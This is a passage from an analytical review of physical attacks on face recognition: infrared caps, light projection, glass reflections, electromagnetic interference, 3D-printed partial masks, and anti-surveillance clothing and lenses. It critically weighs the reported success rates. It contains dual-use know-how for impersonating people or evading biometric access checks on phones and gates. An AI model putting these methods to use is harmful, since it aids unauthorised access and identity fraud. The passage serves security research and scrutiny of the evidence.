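The colour score in the Ben-Gurion study measures how colourful the added makeup is. It averaged 2.64 for the computed designs and 2.85 for the random ones, so heavier makeup doesn't explain the attack's success. The score doesn't measure whether a guard would find the face odd, and Guetta and colleagues report no test with observers. They criticise the eye-shadow sticker as conspicuous, and An and colleagues also found visible differences at its edges, although Yin and colleagues call their attack imperceptible.

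An and colleagues had a cosmetology student apply their makeup design, and they surveyed 240 people online about pictures from their attack and from the Carnegie Mellon eyeglass attack. They report that about 70% more participants considered the glasses more noticeable than the makeup. However, brightly patterned glasses are easy to notice, which makes them an easy comparison, and the reported result does not compare the design with ordinary makeup.

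Painted chevrons, like CV Dazzle looks, would attract attention almost anywhere. The Luxembourg researchers intend them for settings such as protests, where the wearer wants to avoid automated identification and doesn't mind being noticed. They concede that covering the face would usually be simpler and protect anonymity better.

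## Projected light, infrared, reflections and electromagnetic interference

Paint and printed patches replace the skin's colour, whereas light adds to it. If ambient light of strength $E$ falls on skin that reflects a share $\rho$ of it, and a projector adds light of strength $P$, the camera receives

$$I=\rho\,(E+P)$$

in each colour channel. Since $P$ can't be negative, an attacker can brighten a cheek but not darken it. To make an eyebrow look darker, he has to brighten the skin around it. The effect also depends on the room. If $P$ is 50 and $E$ is 100, the lit spot is 50% brighter than the skin beside it, but if $E$ is 1,000, it is only 5% brighter. In return, the attacker can change the pattern within seconds and use wavelengths that people can't see.

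### Infrared lamps against a face detector

People see wavelengths from about 380 to 780 nanometres, while digital camera sensors respond from about 200 to 1,100. Yamada, Gohshi and Echizen (2013), in *Privacy Visor*, used this difference to keep people's faces out of strangers' photographs without hiding those faces from the person they are talking to. They fitted goggles with 11 small lamps that shine near-infrared light at 870 nanometres towards the camera.

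They targeted the Viola-Jones detector. To decide where to place the lamps, they overlaid the features of a trained version and found that the areas it relies on being dark lie mainly around the eyes and nose. They put the lamps there because light can only disrupt the dark areas. Harvey's makeup for CV Dazzle could also darken the bright areas.

The researchers photographed ten people from the front and from 10 and 20 degrees to the side, at distances of 1 to 20 metres. Without the goggles, or with the lamps off, the detector found every frontal face closer than 16 metres and every face at 20 degrees closer than 11 metres. With the lamps on, it found no face at any distance or angle. The photographs with the lamps off show that the light, not the goggles themselves, caused the failure.

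However, the room was very dim, at 67.5 lux, and the camera used a long exposure of a tenth of a second. Stronger room light would make the lamps less prominent in the picture, but Yamada and colleagues did not test this. They also tested only the detector they had used to place the lamps, and no neural detectors. CIO's *How Japan's Privacy Visor fools face-recognition cameras* describes a later version with an angled white plastic sheet that reflects light towards the camera. This version needs no lamps, and neither do the infrared-blocking glasses that companies now sell.

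### Infrared spots that imitate another face

*Invisible Mask* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2018) puts infrared lamps under the peak of a cap, aimed at the wearer's skin rather than at the camera. A camera shows the infrared as pale purple because its blue sensors respond to it most and its green ones least.

To impersonate someone, the program draws soft round spots on the attacker's photograph $x$ and adjusts them until the embedding approaches the target's. In simplified form, the altered picture is

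$$x'=x+A\,c\sum_i s_i\,e^{-d_i^2/2\sigma_i^2}$$

where $d_i$ is the distance from the centre of spot $i$, $\sigma_i$ sets its size and $s_i$ its brightness. $A$ is the overall strength and $c$ the measured colour, a red, green and blue ratio of 0.0852 : 0.0533 : 0.1521. With five spots, the search sets only 21 numbers. This rules out many patterns that would work better, but the wearer can reproduce the result by moving and dimming lamps while a program compares the camera's picture with the computed one.

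The team had the weights of the recogniser, FaceNet, which accepted a match if the squared distance between two embeddings was below 1.242. For embeddings of length one, the squared distance is $2-2\cos\theta$, so this threshold corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.38.

Zhou and colleagues report that one experimenter managed to pass as each of four people from the LFW photographs within ten minutes per target. The team chose the four at random from people whose distance to him was already below 1.4 (a similarity above 0.30), so he started close to a match. For one target, copying the computed spots was not enough, and he had to move the lamps by trial and error while watching the distance.

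The paper's success rate of "over 70%" comes from image files, not from people wearing the cap. It is the share of targets for whom the program found a solution, counting only targets who already resembled the attacker.

| Squared distance before the attack | Solutions found, three attackers |
|---|---|
| 1.242–1.40 | 73–76% |
| 1.40–1.55 | 47–48% |
| 1.55–1.70 | 14–19% |

The team left out anyone further away. On average, the spots reduced the distance by 0.23, which raises the similarity by only about 0.115.

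Zhou and colleagues also claim a 100% success rate for dodging, but they tested whether the attack evaded face detection. The experimenter turned his head in front of a camera for five seconds, and the software that locates facial landmarks did not find a face in any frame. They do not report a clip with the lamps off.

The experiment used a single wearer because of the heat. The lamps delivered an estimated 2,100 watts per square metre to the skin, roughly 50% more than sunlight, so the experimenter rested for five minutes after each minute of exposure. The study did not determine whether longer use, such as walking past street cameras with the lamps on, would harm the eyes or skin.

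### Visible patterns from a projector

A projector can produce a far more detailed pattern than a few lamps, provided that the colours and positions come out right. In 2020, Nguyen, Arora and colleagues, in *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, calibrated both before each attack. For position, they matched points on the face in the camera's view with the same points in the projector's view. For colour, let $G$ be the change that the projector makes to a colour, $C$ the change that the camera makes, and $h$ the colour the program wants to add. They needed a correction $\Upsilon$ such that

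$$C\big(G(\Upsilon(h))\big)=h,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Upsilon=(C\circ G)^{-1}$$

They estimated it by projecting known colours onto a white background and photographing them. The equation is no use where $h$ is negative, because projected light can't darken a face. A white background also reflects colours differently from skin, so they sometimes adjusted the projector by hand.

The attacker computes the pattern on the spot, which leaves little time for averaging the loss over many viewing conditions. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the pictures instead. They combined the attacker's photograph with shifted, rotated and resized copies $T_i(x)$ into one image,

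$$\bar x=w_0x+\sum_i w_iT_i(x)$$

and computed the loss for that image and for the original. This is much faster, but a pattern that works on the average picture doesn't necessarily work on each of the pictures in it.

The test involved 50 people in a room with fixed lighting. A webcam filmed each person for about 30 seconds while they moved their head naturally. The threshold was strict, with a false match rate of 0.01%. The team had the weights of FaceNet and SphereFace, and used patterns computed on FaceNet to attack an unnamed commercial system.

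| Goal | FaceNet | SphereFace | Commercial system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass as the actor Rowan Atkinson | 23 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Pass as one of three other celebrities | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 | Not tested |
| Pass as one of the five most similar people in LFW | 44 of 50 | 39 of 50 | Not tested |
| Dodge recognition | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Fifteen of 25 (60%) is a high success rate for impersonating someone on a commercial system without querying it. The generator-restricted eyeglass frames reached at most 35%, and only in image files. But with so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 80%. An attempt also counted as a success if a single video frame in 30 seconds exceeded the threshold, so a system that takes one photograph would probably accept fewer of these attempts.

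Nguyen and colleagues did not project plain or random light for comparison. This matters little for impersonation, since random light is unlikely to make 15 people match Rowan Atkinson at such a strict threshold, but the dodging results could be partly due to glare. The attack failed when strong room light overpowered the projector, when the projection was out of focus or when the head turned too far. Projecting light over most of the face could also stop the detector from finding the face, and the team had more success projecting onto the cheeks or forehead.

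Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProjAttacker*, replaced the white background with a model of light on skin. As their *Supplementary Material for ProjAttacker* (2025) explains, the program combines the spectrum of the projector, $S_P$, with that of natural light, $S_N$, and the reflectance of skin at each wavelength, $\rho(\lambda)$. In standard colour theory, the first of the three resulting colour values is

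$$X=\int\big(S_P(\lambda)+S_N(\lambda)\big)\,\rho(\lambda)\,\bar x(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

where $\bar x$ is one of three standard curves that describe human colour vision. The other two values use the other curves, and the program converts all three to red, green and blue. A neural network then imitates the camera's own processing, such as contrast adjustment and noise reduction, so that gradients can pass through that stage too.

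The model uses the spectrum of sunlight and a reflectance curve for Asian skin, so the colours may be less accurate under indoor lamps or on other skin types. The projected pattern contains eyebrows, eyes and a nose, which the attacker lines up with his own. Liu and colleagues say that alignment errors were negligible in 50 physical tests, but the supplement gives no rates for them.

They also argue that projected light is better suited to passing liveness checks than a mask, because it leaves the face uncovered. *Adversarial Camouflage* objects that the method needs special equipment and controlled lighting. *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System* (2025) reports that, even with corrections for the devices' resolution and colour, similarity scores fell by 14% on average between image files and real projection, so a score of 0.50 would become 0.43.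 These attacks all target ordinary cameras, but Li et al. (2023), in *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition*, used light against systems that measure depth.

### A second face reflected in glass

In October 2026, Fitzsimmons and Czajka, in *Ghost Attack*, adapted Pepper's Ghost, a nineteenth-century stage illusion. A sheet of glass stands at 45 degrees between the face and the camera, and a tablet lying flat shows another person's face. The camera sees the first face through the glass and the second reflected in it:

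$$I_{\text{captured}}=(1-R)\,I_{\text{face}}+R\,I_{\text{ghost}}$$

The attacker doesn't compute a pattern or need access to the recogniser. The reflectance $R$ follows from the angle $\theta_i$ at which light meets the glass and the angle $\theta_t$ at which it continues inside, both measured from the perpendicular. With a refractive index of 1.5 for the glass, light that arrives at 45 degrees continues at about 28. For the two directions of polarisation,

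$$R_s=\frac{\sin^2(\theta_i-\theta_t)}{\sin^2(\theta_i+\theta_t)},\qquad R_p=\frac{\tan^2(\theta_i-\theta_t)}{\tan^2(\theta_i+\theta_t)}$$

At 45 degrees these come to 9.2% and 0.8%, an average of 5% for one surface. A sheet has two surfaces, which together reflect about 9%, the figure that Fitzsimmons and Czajka give. The ghost therefore has to be about ten times as bright as the real face to contribute equally to the picture.

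The researchers tested photographs of 100 people instead of live faces. They showed the photographs on a laptop within 36 inches (91 centimetres) of a phone camera, in a room lit by daylight. They kept the tablet at full brightness and dimmed the laptop until the ghost was ten times as bright, which an attacker can't do with his own face. Suppose the tablet shows skin at 400 nits, a measure of how bright a surface looks, and real skin reflects 40% of the light falling on it. The ghost would then supply about 38% of the light in the picture in an office at 500 lux, and about 3% outdoors at 10,000 lux.

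The table shows the share of video frames in which each of five recognisers accepted the picture as one of three people. The frames cover a range of ghost strengths. FMR is the false match rate.

| Recogniser | Original person, 5% FMR | Reflected person, 5% FMR | A third person, 5% FMR | Reflected person, 1% FMR | A third person, 1% FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 37.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.04% |
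| AdaFace | 59.5% | 8.4% | 0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| buffalo_l | 61.9% | 9.3% | 0% | 7.3% | 0% |
| VGG-Face | 55.6% | 6.1% | 20.4% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| ArcFace | 57.0% | 6.7% | 25.3% | 0% | 13.5% |

Fitzsimmons and Czajka report that ArcFace had the highest overall false acceptance rate, 32.75%. But most of the falsely accepted frames matched somebody who appeared on neither screen, and at the stricter threshold ArcFace never accepted the reflected person. AdaFace and buffalo_l are more worrying for an access system, because all their false acceptances were of the intended target. At a 1% false match rate, AdaFace accepted at least one frame in 22 of the 100 videos, and buffalo_l did so in 27. Even that threshold is a hundred times as permissive as the one in Nguyen and colleagues' test.

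The ghost was better at hiding the original person. Without it, four of the recognisers always matched the original person and MagFace failed to do so 15% of the time. The researchers say MagFace withstood the attack. It did resist impersonation, but with the ghost it recognised the original person in only 37% of frames.

They also claim that the attack evades liveness checks. Every face in the test was a photograph on a laptop screen, which a liveness check should reject. Yet three checks accepted 94.3%, 89.8% and 95% of frames as live without any ghost, and 94.5%, 79.5% and 89.3% with the ghost at full strength, so the ghost made two of them slightly less likely to accept a frame. The researchers take the high acceptance rates as a sign that live subjects would give the same results, but the rates show only that the checks failed to recognise a screen.

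The results for morphing checks are more informative. A morph blends two people's photographs into one picture that matches them both, which could let them share a passport. The researchers trained four detectors and set them to raise few false alarms.

| Detector | Ghost frames missed | Ordinary digital morphs missed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16% | 40% |
| ConvNeXT | 20% | 0% |
| EfficientNet | 51% | 0% |
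| ViT-B/16 | 61% | 100% |

ConvNeXT and EfficientNet caught every digital morph, but ConvNeXT missed a fifth of the ghost frames and EfficientNet missed half. Training on digital morphs therefore did not fully prepare them for an optical mixture. The other two models performed poorly even at their normal task. The ghost also did not work as a morph, since fewer than 0.5% of frames matched both people.

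### Interference with the camera's signal

The same two researchers had published a different attack in July 2026, in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*. They held a copper loop around a phone and used a radio signal to disturb the camera while it read out its sensor, which made coloured vertical lines move across the picture. The attack does not change the face, and the researchers say it is not a presentation attack. They did not use a recogniser to compute the lines, so it is an adversarial attack only in a loose sense.

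The faces were again photographs on a laptop, this time of 50 people. The table shows how often seven recognisers failed to match two pictures of the same person, at a false match rate of 0.1%.

| Recogniser | No interference | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| SFace | 6.1% | 8.1% |
| GhostFaceNet | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| buffalo_l | 0% | 0% |
| antelopev2 | 0% | 0% |
| VeriLook (commercial) | 0% | 22% |
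| DINOv3 | 0.7% | 100% |

The 100% figure comes from DINOv3, a general-purpose image model rather than a specialised face recogniser. VeriLook's result is more relevant to deployed systems: it failed in every frame of the clips for 11 of the 50 people. Two large models trained with the ArcFace loss were unaffected, and the researchers recommend that loss as the best defence. GhostFaceNet also uses it but did no better than the older models, which the researchers attribute to GhostFaceNet's small size.

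For the first three recognisers, the changes were small and varied greatly between people. Interference raised the error rate for 56 to 58% of people, not far above the 50% that random variation could produce. All comparisons were between frames of the same clip, so they do not measure how often a disturbed picture would fail to match a clean enrolled photograph.

The paper also reports that VGG-Face accepted 96% of the disturbed faces as somebody else at a threshold with a 5% false match rate, but it doesn't give the same figure for undisturbed pictures. Even without interference, the formula for one-to-many search gives a 92% chance of at least one false match among 49 other people at a threshold that loose.

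### What people nearby would see

| Attack | Distance from the camera | Lighting | People tested | What a bystander would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy visor | 1–20 m | 67.5 lux | 10 | Goggles with small lamps |
| Infrared cap | Not reported | Not reported | 1 | A cap with small lenses under the peak |
| Projector (Nguyen and colleagues) | Not reported | Fixed room lighting | 50 | A projector and coloured light on the face |
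| Ghost Attack | Up to 91 cm | Indoor daylight | None | A sheet of glass and a lit tablet |
| Electromagnetic interference | Loop within 3 cm of the phone | Not reported | None | A copper loop around the phone |

The infrared cap is probably the least noticeable to someone standing nearby, but a guard watching the camera feed would see purple spots on the wearer's face. The projector is conspicuous, though it might go unnoticed at an unattended door. Fitzsimmons and Czajka suggest hiding the glass and tablet in a briefcase, but the glass still has to be between the face and the camera during the attack.

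The copper loop requires access to the camera itself. The researchers calculated from US exposure limits that members of the public should stay at least 2.1 feet (64 centimetres) from the loop, which is further than many people hold a phone.

None of these groups tested whether an unsuspecting person would notice the attack. Liu and colleagues compared their projection with a generator-restricted patch and a 3D-printed mask by showing 30 people pictures of all three and asking which was stealthiest. The participants had already learned about physical attacks, and their answers can only rank the three methods against each other.

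## Three-dimensional masks, liveness checks and deployed systems

Most of the attacks described so far only had to change the output of a single network. A phone, door terminal or passport gate combines that network with other checks, and an impersonator has to pass all of them in the same attempt.

### What a phone or a gate adds

| Addition | What it should stop | What may still pass |
|---|---|---|
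| Depth camera | Photographs on a screen, large stiff prints | Makeup and thin patches, which barely change the face's shape |
| Infrared camera | Printed colours and visible projections that look different or disappear in infrared | Materials that reflect infrared much as skin does |
| Liveness check on ordinary pictures | Paper edges, glare, shading that doesn't fit the face | Light makeup, objects shaped like a face |
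| Several frames | Impersonation that works at only one angle | Patterns that keep working as the head turns |
| Limit on attempts | Searches that query the target, lamps adjusted by trial and error | Patterns computed in advance on a surrogate |
| Guard | Low hats, patterned glasses, projectors | Makeup that looks ordinary |

The table mostly lists expected results, because few researchers have tested worn patterns against these checks. Yang, Liu and colleagues compared eight worn attacks in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) and found that only two, both from their own group, had been tested against a commercial liveness check.

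A limit on attempts matters most when each attempt has a moderate chance of success. If that chance is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=0.3$, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. In practice, attempts with the same print aren't independent. If the print leaves the similarity score far from the threshold, trying again will rarely help.

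For someone trying to dodge a street camera, extra frames make the task harder, while liveness checks and attempt limits usually play no part.

### Glasses fitted to a simulated head

The earlier of the two attacks is Face3DAdv, which Yang, Dong and colleagues introduced in *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022). They wanted a repeatable test, because other researchers had each used a few volunteers and their own printer, room and lighting. They therefore built a simulator that turns one photograph into a three-dimensional head with a shape $s$ and a colour map, or texture, $t$. A renderer $R$ then draws the head from any viewpoint $V$ under any lighting $L$.

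Face3DAdv uses this simulator to compute an impersonation pattern. It changes the texture only in the area of the glasses and minimises

$$\min_{t^*}\ \mathbb{E}_{V,L}\Big[\big\|f\big(R(s,t^*;V,L)\big)-e_{\text{target}}\big\|^2\Big]$$

This is expectation over transformation with a turning head in place of a flat picture. The program samples each condition $i$, with current loss $J_i$, with probability

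$$P_i=\frac{e^{J_i}}{\sum_k e^{J_k}}$$

so a condition with a loss of 1.6 comes up twice as often as one with a loss of 0.9. Zheng and colleagues had done the reverse with their forehead sticker, giving the easier conditions more weight at first. The choice made little difference here: compared with equal sampling, it raised success by at most 2.3 percentage points and slightly lowered it in two of nine comparisons.

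The simulated test covered 200 heads, each under 188 conditions. When pose and lighting varied together, glasses computed on ArcFace passed as the target 20% of the time on CosFace and 32% of the time on FaceNet. Xiao and colleagues' generator-restricted patches, computed without the head model, passed 15% and 27% of the time, respectively.

Five volunteers wore 3D-printed glasses, and each tried to get the face recognition model CosFace to identify them as one person from the LFW dataset. The researchers also sent pictures to a commercial liveness service.

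| Method | Head moving up and down | Head turning sideways | Changing light | Accepted as live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator-restricted patch | 42% | 54% | 58% | 5% |
| Face3DAdv | 65% | 69% | 72% | 86% |

The largest difference is in liveness. Yang and colleagues attribute it to their pattern, which hardly changes the depth of the face. But the service received pictures, not depth-camera readings, so it may have reacted to how a flat patch looks on a curved face. The paper also gives no acceptance rate for the volunteers' bare faces.

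The group concludes that its simulator approximates the physical results. The two methods rank in the same order in both tests, but the success rates are harder to compare because the paper doesn't state whether the worn glasses were made using CosFace's own weights or another network. In simulation, Face3DAdv succeeded on CosFace 87 to 99% of the time with CosFace's weights and 32 to 47% of the time with another network.

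A further test, run only in simulation, used a recogniser that takes both depth and colour images. Face3DAdv leaves the depth image almost unchanged, so any success must come from changes to the colour image. The test is therefore weak evidence about systems that compare the shape of the face.

### A printed piece of another face

The second attack, AT3D (adversarial textured 3D meshes), changes the shape as well. The attacker glues a coloured resin print over part of the face. Yang and colleagues designed versions that cover the area around the eyes, the eyes and nose together, or the lower face.

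According to the paper, the mesh for the eye-and-nose version has 35,709 vertices (the corners of its triangles). Each vertex has three coordinates and three colour values, so a direct search would have to set more than 200,000 numbers. Neighbouring vertices can also move independently, which produces rough surfaces, triangles that cut through each other and stray points.

AT3D searches the coefficients of a 3D morphable model instead, the kind of template face that the Illinois team had used to attach a pattern to skin. The shape $S$ and the colours $T$ are

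$$S=\bar S+B_{\text{id}}\,\alpha+B_{\text{exp}}\,\beta,\qquad T=\bar T+B_{\text{tex}}\,\tau$$

where $\bar S$ and $\bar T$ describe the average face. Each column of a matrix $B$ is one way in which scanned faces differ in identity, expression or colour. The program adjusts 80 identity coefficients $\alpha$, 64 expression coefficients $\beta$ and 80 colour coefficients $\tau$, 224 numbers in all, to raise the similarity to the target. Suppose, as an invented example, that one column widens the nose, moving a point on the nostril by 2 millimetres and one on the bridge by 0.2. A coefficient of 0.5 moves them by 1 millimetre and 0.1. The points always move together, so the result still looks like part of a face.

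As with Xiao and colleagues' portrait generator, this should help attacks transfer between recognisers, which have all learned to respond to facial features. The table shows how often impersonation succeeded in image files across 400 pairs from CelebA-HQ. ArcFace was the surrogate, and the flat patches were made with expectation over transformation.

| Region and method | ArcFace (surrogate) | CosFace | ResNet50 | Commercial service |
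|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes, flat patch | 99% | 35% | 36% | 16% |
| Eyes, vertex search | 63% | 38% | 33% | 28% |
| Eyes, coefficient search | 97% | 59% | 66% | 54% |
| Eyes and nose, flat patch | 99.5% | 74% | 79% | 36% |
| Eyes and nose, vertex search | 97% | 84% | 78% | 75% |
| Eyes and nose, coefficient search | 100% | 82% | 94% | 87% |

The coefficient search transferred best in most cases, though not to CosFace when the print covered both eyes and nose. Yang and colleagues suggest that the vertex search does worse because it overfits the surrogate and gets stuck at poor solutions. The results around the eyes favour the second explanation. An overfitted pattern should succeed on the surrogate, ArcFace, and fail elsewhere, as the flat patch does, but the vertex search reached only 63% on ArcFace.

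The starting point mattered at least as much as the search method. With ResNet50 as the surrogate, meshes that started from the attacker's own face fooled ArcFace 43% of the time and the commercial service 42%. Meshes that started from the target's shape and colours in the attacker's pose fooled them 86% and 85% of the time. Both versions always fooled ResNet50.

Much of the effect may therefore come from wearing a copy of the target's eyes and nose. Xiao and colleagues had checked for this by pasting on the target's eye region without any computation. The AT3D paper has no such control, so it doesn't show how much the adversarial search adds to an ordinary realistic partial mask.

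### Commercial services, phones and access control

For the physical test, the group made prints for 50 pairs of attacker and target and tried them on three categories of commercial system.

| Category | What the group measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three recognition services | Mean similarity to the target, out of 100 | From 22, 9 and 24 without the print to 82, 84 and 75 with it |
| Four liveness services | Pairs accepted as live | 46, 48, 41 and 48 of 50 |
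| Two phones and two access-control devices | Pairs that passed both recognition and the liveness check | 23 of 50 on one device; 6, 7 and 3 of 10 on the others |

The paper gives average similarities for the recognition services but no acceptance rates, which would depend on each customer's threshold. The liveness services took pictures as input. The phones had colour and depth cameras, and the access-control devices also had infrared, so the last row is the hardest test.

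Yang and colleagues withhold the makers' names and don't say which results belong to the phones. But every device accepted at least three pairs, so the attack worked on both phones and both access-control devices. The rates for the devices with only ten pairs are very uncertain. A result of 3 of 10 has a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%.

On the device tested with all 50 pairs, 33 passed recognition and 23 of those also passed the liveness check. The check stopped 10 of the 33 (30%), whereas the separate liveness services rejected only 4 to 18% of the prints. Extra sensors may explain the difference, but the paper doesn't test them separately.

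The paper also doesn't report how many tries each pair had or how the group enrolled the targets, and both would affect how far the results apply to a stolen phone. A phone that stored a depth map of its owner would have more to compare than one that stored a photograph. The group didn't try flat patches on the four devices. Its example pictures show flat attacks standing out in depth and infrared, but not how often these devices would reject them.

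The 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues attributes AT3D's success after realistic capture to its modelling of the steps between the object and the recogniser. The device results support the claim that AT3D succeeds, but not this explanation. AT3D's loss function includes neither printing errors nor camera processing, and it uses one pose and one lighting condition per attacker. The method's success may owe more to starting from realistic facial features.

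Liu and colleagues say that attacks with human-skin masks often fail liveness checks. The AT3D prints had acceptance rates of 82 to 96%, which conflicts with this claim, although the prints covered only part of the face. Liu and colleagues also say that such masks are hard to make and inconvenient to swap between users, and AT3D does need a new print for each pair of attacker and target.

### Light that falsifies the depth map

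A resin print can only add points on its own surface. Li et al. used light to make a scanner place points where there is no surface at all. Their target was structured-light scanning, in which a projector casts stripes on the face and a camera films them from another angle. The stripes bend with the shape of the face. To measure the bend, the scanner shifts the stripes in $N$ steps and computes a phase for each camera pixel:

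$$\varphi=\arctan\frac{\sum_n I_n\sin(2\pi n/N)}{\sum_n I_n\cos(2\pi n/N)}$$

Here $I_n$ is the pixel's brightness in picture $n$, counting from zero. If four pictures give 100, 150, 100 and 50, the upper sum is 100 and the lower sum is 0. The phase is then 90 degrees, a quarter of the way through one cycle of light and dark. The scanner combines the phase with a count of whole cycles to find which projector column lit the pixel, then uses that column to calculate the distance.

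Light that changes these brightness values changes the phase, and with it the depth. In one version of the attack, the attacker alters the scanner's own stripes, which Li et al. concede an outsider usually can't do. The other version adds light $x$ from a second projector. It targets a scanner that uses a neural network to estimate depth from a single striped picture. In simplified form, the program minimises

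$$\mathbb{E}_T\big[\ell_{\text{adv}}\big]+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{RMSE}+\lambda_2\sum_{u,v}\mathrm{Sen}(u,v)\,|x(u,v)|$$

The first term is the attack loss, averaged over random three-dimensional head movements $T$. The second penalises differences between the reconstructed face and the real one, to keep the reconstruction realistic. The third penalises added light, most heavily at the centre of the face and in its flat areas, where the researchers thought people would notice changes soonest.

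Li et al. report average success rates of 47% for impersonation and 95% for dodging, but these averages don't separate simulated attacks from physical ones. The attack used the models' weights, and the targets were closed-set classifiers. For the physical tests, the team built a scanner from an industrial camera and home projectors and placed it about 1.5 metres from the face. The paper mentions Apple's Face ID as an example of structured-light recognition, but this scanner does not represent a phone well.

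### Lenses that block infrared

Blocking a phone's infrared light is much simpler than falsifying the depth map. In July 2025, the online eyewear retailer Zenni Optical launched ID Guard, a pink lens coating that reflects near-infrared light (Help Net Security, *Zenni ID Guard disrupts unwanted infrared facial tracking*, 2025). The company markets the coating as privacy protection, but its director of digital innovation told Doud (2025) that it was designed to make glasses more comfortable outdoors.

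404 Media's *Zenni’s Anti-Facial Recognition Glasses are Eyewear for Our Paranoid Age* describes a test in which the wearer couldn't unlock an iPhone with Face ID and the lenses blacked out the eyes in infrared photographs. Someone could probably still match a daylight photograph from an ordinary camera in a face database.

The glasses therefore affect only infrared sensing. They don't carry a computed pattern, and the recogniser works normally if it receives a good picture from another camera. Nearly all the recognisers in the studies described so far use ordinary colour photographs, as do the common systems that 404 Media warns about, so Doud's claim that most facial recognition uses infrared makes the lenses sound far more useful than they are. For a phone owner, the main effect is having to take the glasses off or enter a passcode.

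### Clothing that targets detectors

In July 2026 the Guardian asked whether "adversarial clothing" was about to become mainstream. *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* (Yaacov, 2026) quotes from that report and describes Urban Privacy, a Leipzig label that uses large prints meant to confuse face recognition. Experts it cites caution that such clothing works better in some systems and conditions than in others, but the article gives no test results for the prints. The label's phone pouch blocks radio signals and has no effect on cameras. Nick Tidball of Vollebak predicted to the Guardian that one celebrity could make such clothes popular, but he doesn't currently sell any designed to hinder recognition.

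In August, TechCrunch reported on noRecognition, a project by the security professional Bill Swearingen whose patterns are meant to prevent the detection of people, vehicles and faces. *Anti-Surveillance Tech Is Coming as the Demand for Anti-AI Detection Increases*, a newsletter article by the founder of a scam-protection company, lists the project's own test results. The patterns escaped detection in 86% of face-detection tests, 90% of tests with a common person detector, and 61.7% of tests with a detector extracted from a real surveillance camera.

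Nearly all these figures come from simulated printing and photography, but the project compares each pattern with a plain black panel of the same size, a control that many academic studies lack. According to the project, no single pattern defeats all 11 of its detectors, and Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that a pattern that beats one model often won't beat several.

In the first public test, at the Def Con security conference in August, Swearingen and a media company covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a pattern and drove it past a surveillance camera made by Flock. TechSpot reports that he told TechCrunch they had "proved it was effective", but the newsletter adds that the wheels caused problems. The test covered only vehicle detection, so it provides no evidence about faces. A patterned shirt might hide its wearer from a person detector and still leave the face visible to a separate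 face detector and recogniser.

### Makeup advice for protesters

On October 11, 2026, the Indian actor Richa Chadha advised protesters to use makeup against face recognition cameras. According to The Indian Express, she suggested drawing an extra eye or pair of lips, painting coloured camouflage on the skin and covering the eyebrows with concealer. The newspaper reports no test of these designs.

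Extra eyes and lips might confuse a face detector, while camouflage and hidden eyebrows would more plausibly affect recognition. Existing research gives little reason to rely on either approach. Harvey designed the original CV Dazzle looks for an older detector, and the random face paint in the Luxembourg study had little effect. Several computed patches worked best near the eyebrows, but none of those studies tested concealer.

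The Indian Express also cites the Ben-Gurion makeup experiment and correctly notes that its success doesn't show that just any unusual makeup would work. The newspaper quotes the university's description of a success rate of up to 98%, which omits that the system recognised the participants in fewer than half of the frames even without makeup.

| Product or advice | What it acts on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
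| Zenni ID Guard | Infrared sensing only | One press test |
| Urban Privacy prints | Face recognition, according to the designers | No test results reported |
| noRecognition patterns | Person, vehicle and face detection | Mostly simulation, plus one drive with a car |
| Chadha's makeup | Face detection or recognition, depending on the design | No test reported |

### Use outside the laboratory

None of these papers and news reports documents a criminal or traveller using a computed pattern to get past a face recognition system. The closest cases are demonstrations. The AT3D group unlocked devices on which it had enrolled the targets itself, and the Face3DAdv paper mentions patches that fooled a vending machine's payment system, citing GeekPwn, a hacking contest. But research on attack methods and coverage of consumer products are unlikely to report a real case, and someone who passed an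 unattended gate with a printed mesh might leave no sign of it.

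## How success is measured and whether the rates compare

The 2019 Carnegie Mellon eyeglasses dodged recognition in 97% of video frames, while two of the six impersonations in 2016 each worked in only 16% of photographs. A wearer could still be recognised by a camera despite the 97% rate, or open a door that has no match threshold despite the 16% rate, because the outcome depends on how many pictures the system takes and how it uses them.

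### Frames, attempts and people

Suppose a street camera takes 30 usable pictures of a passer-by, each picture has a 97% chance of not matching her, and one match is enough to identify her. If the results were independent, her chance of evading all 30 would be

$$0.97^{30}\approx 0.40$$

Under the same assumption, an impersonator with a 16% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in five attempts with a probability of

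$$1-0.84^{5}\approx 0.58$$

But video frames are not independent, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same pose in the same light. The passer-by's chance of never being matched could be anywhere between 10% and 97%. At a 3% match rate, a 30-frame clip contains 0.9 matches on average. If no clip has more than one match, 90% of clips have one and 10% have none. If the matches fill every frame of some clips, those make up 3% of clips and the other 97% have none. For the five attempts, the corresponding range is 16% to 80%.

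The corridor test of the universal mask suggests that matches cluster in time. When people wore masks printed with an ordinary face, the system recognised them in about 30% of frames. It needed seven matches in ten consecutive frames to identify someone. If matches were independent between frames, a given stretch of ten would meet that requirement about 1% of the time, yet the system identified at least 25 of the 30 wearers. A walk contains many such stretches, but the matches probably also came in runs, for example while the wearer faced the camera.

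Clustering also makes a result less precise than the number of frames suggests. If a study takes $m$ frames in each group and the correlation between frames in the same group is $r$, then $n$ frames carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. Gong and colleagues' 400 frames of people in decorative masks came in groups of ten. With an assumed correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 73 independent frames, and the margin of error around the 85% success rate grows from 3.5 to about 8 percentage points. That is roughly the gap between their mask and the older one they compared it with.

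### Choices that raise or lower a rate

| Choice | Higher success rate | Lower success rate |
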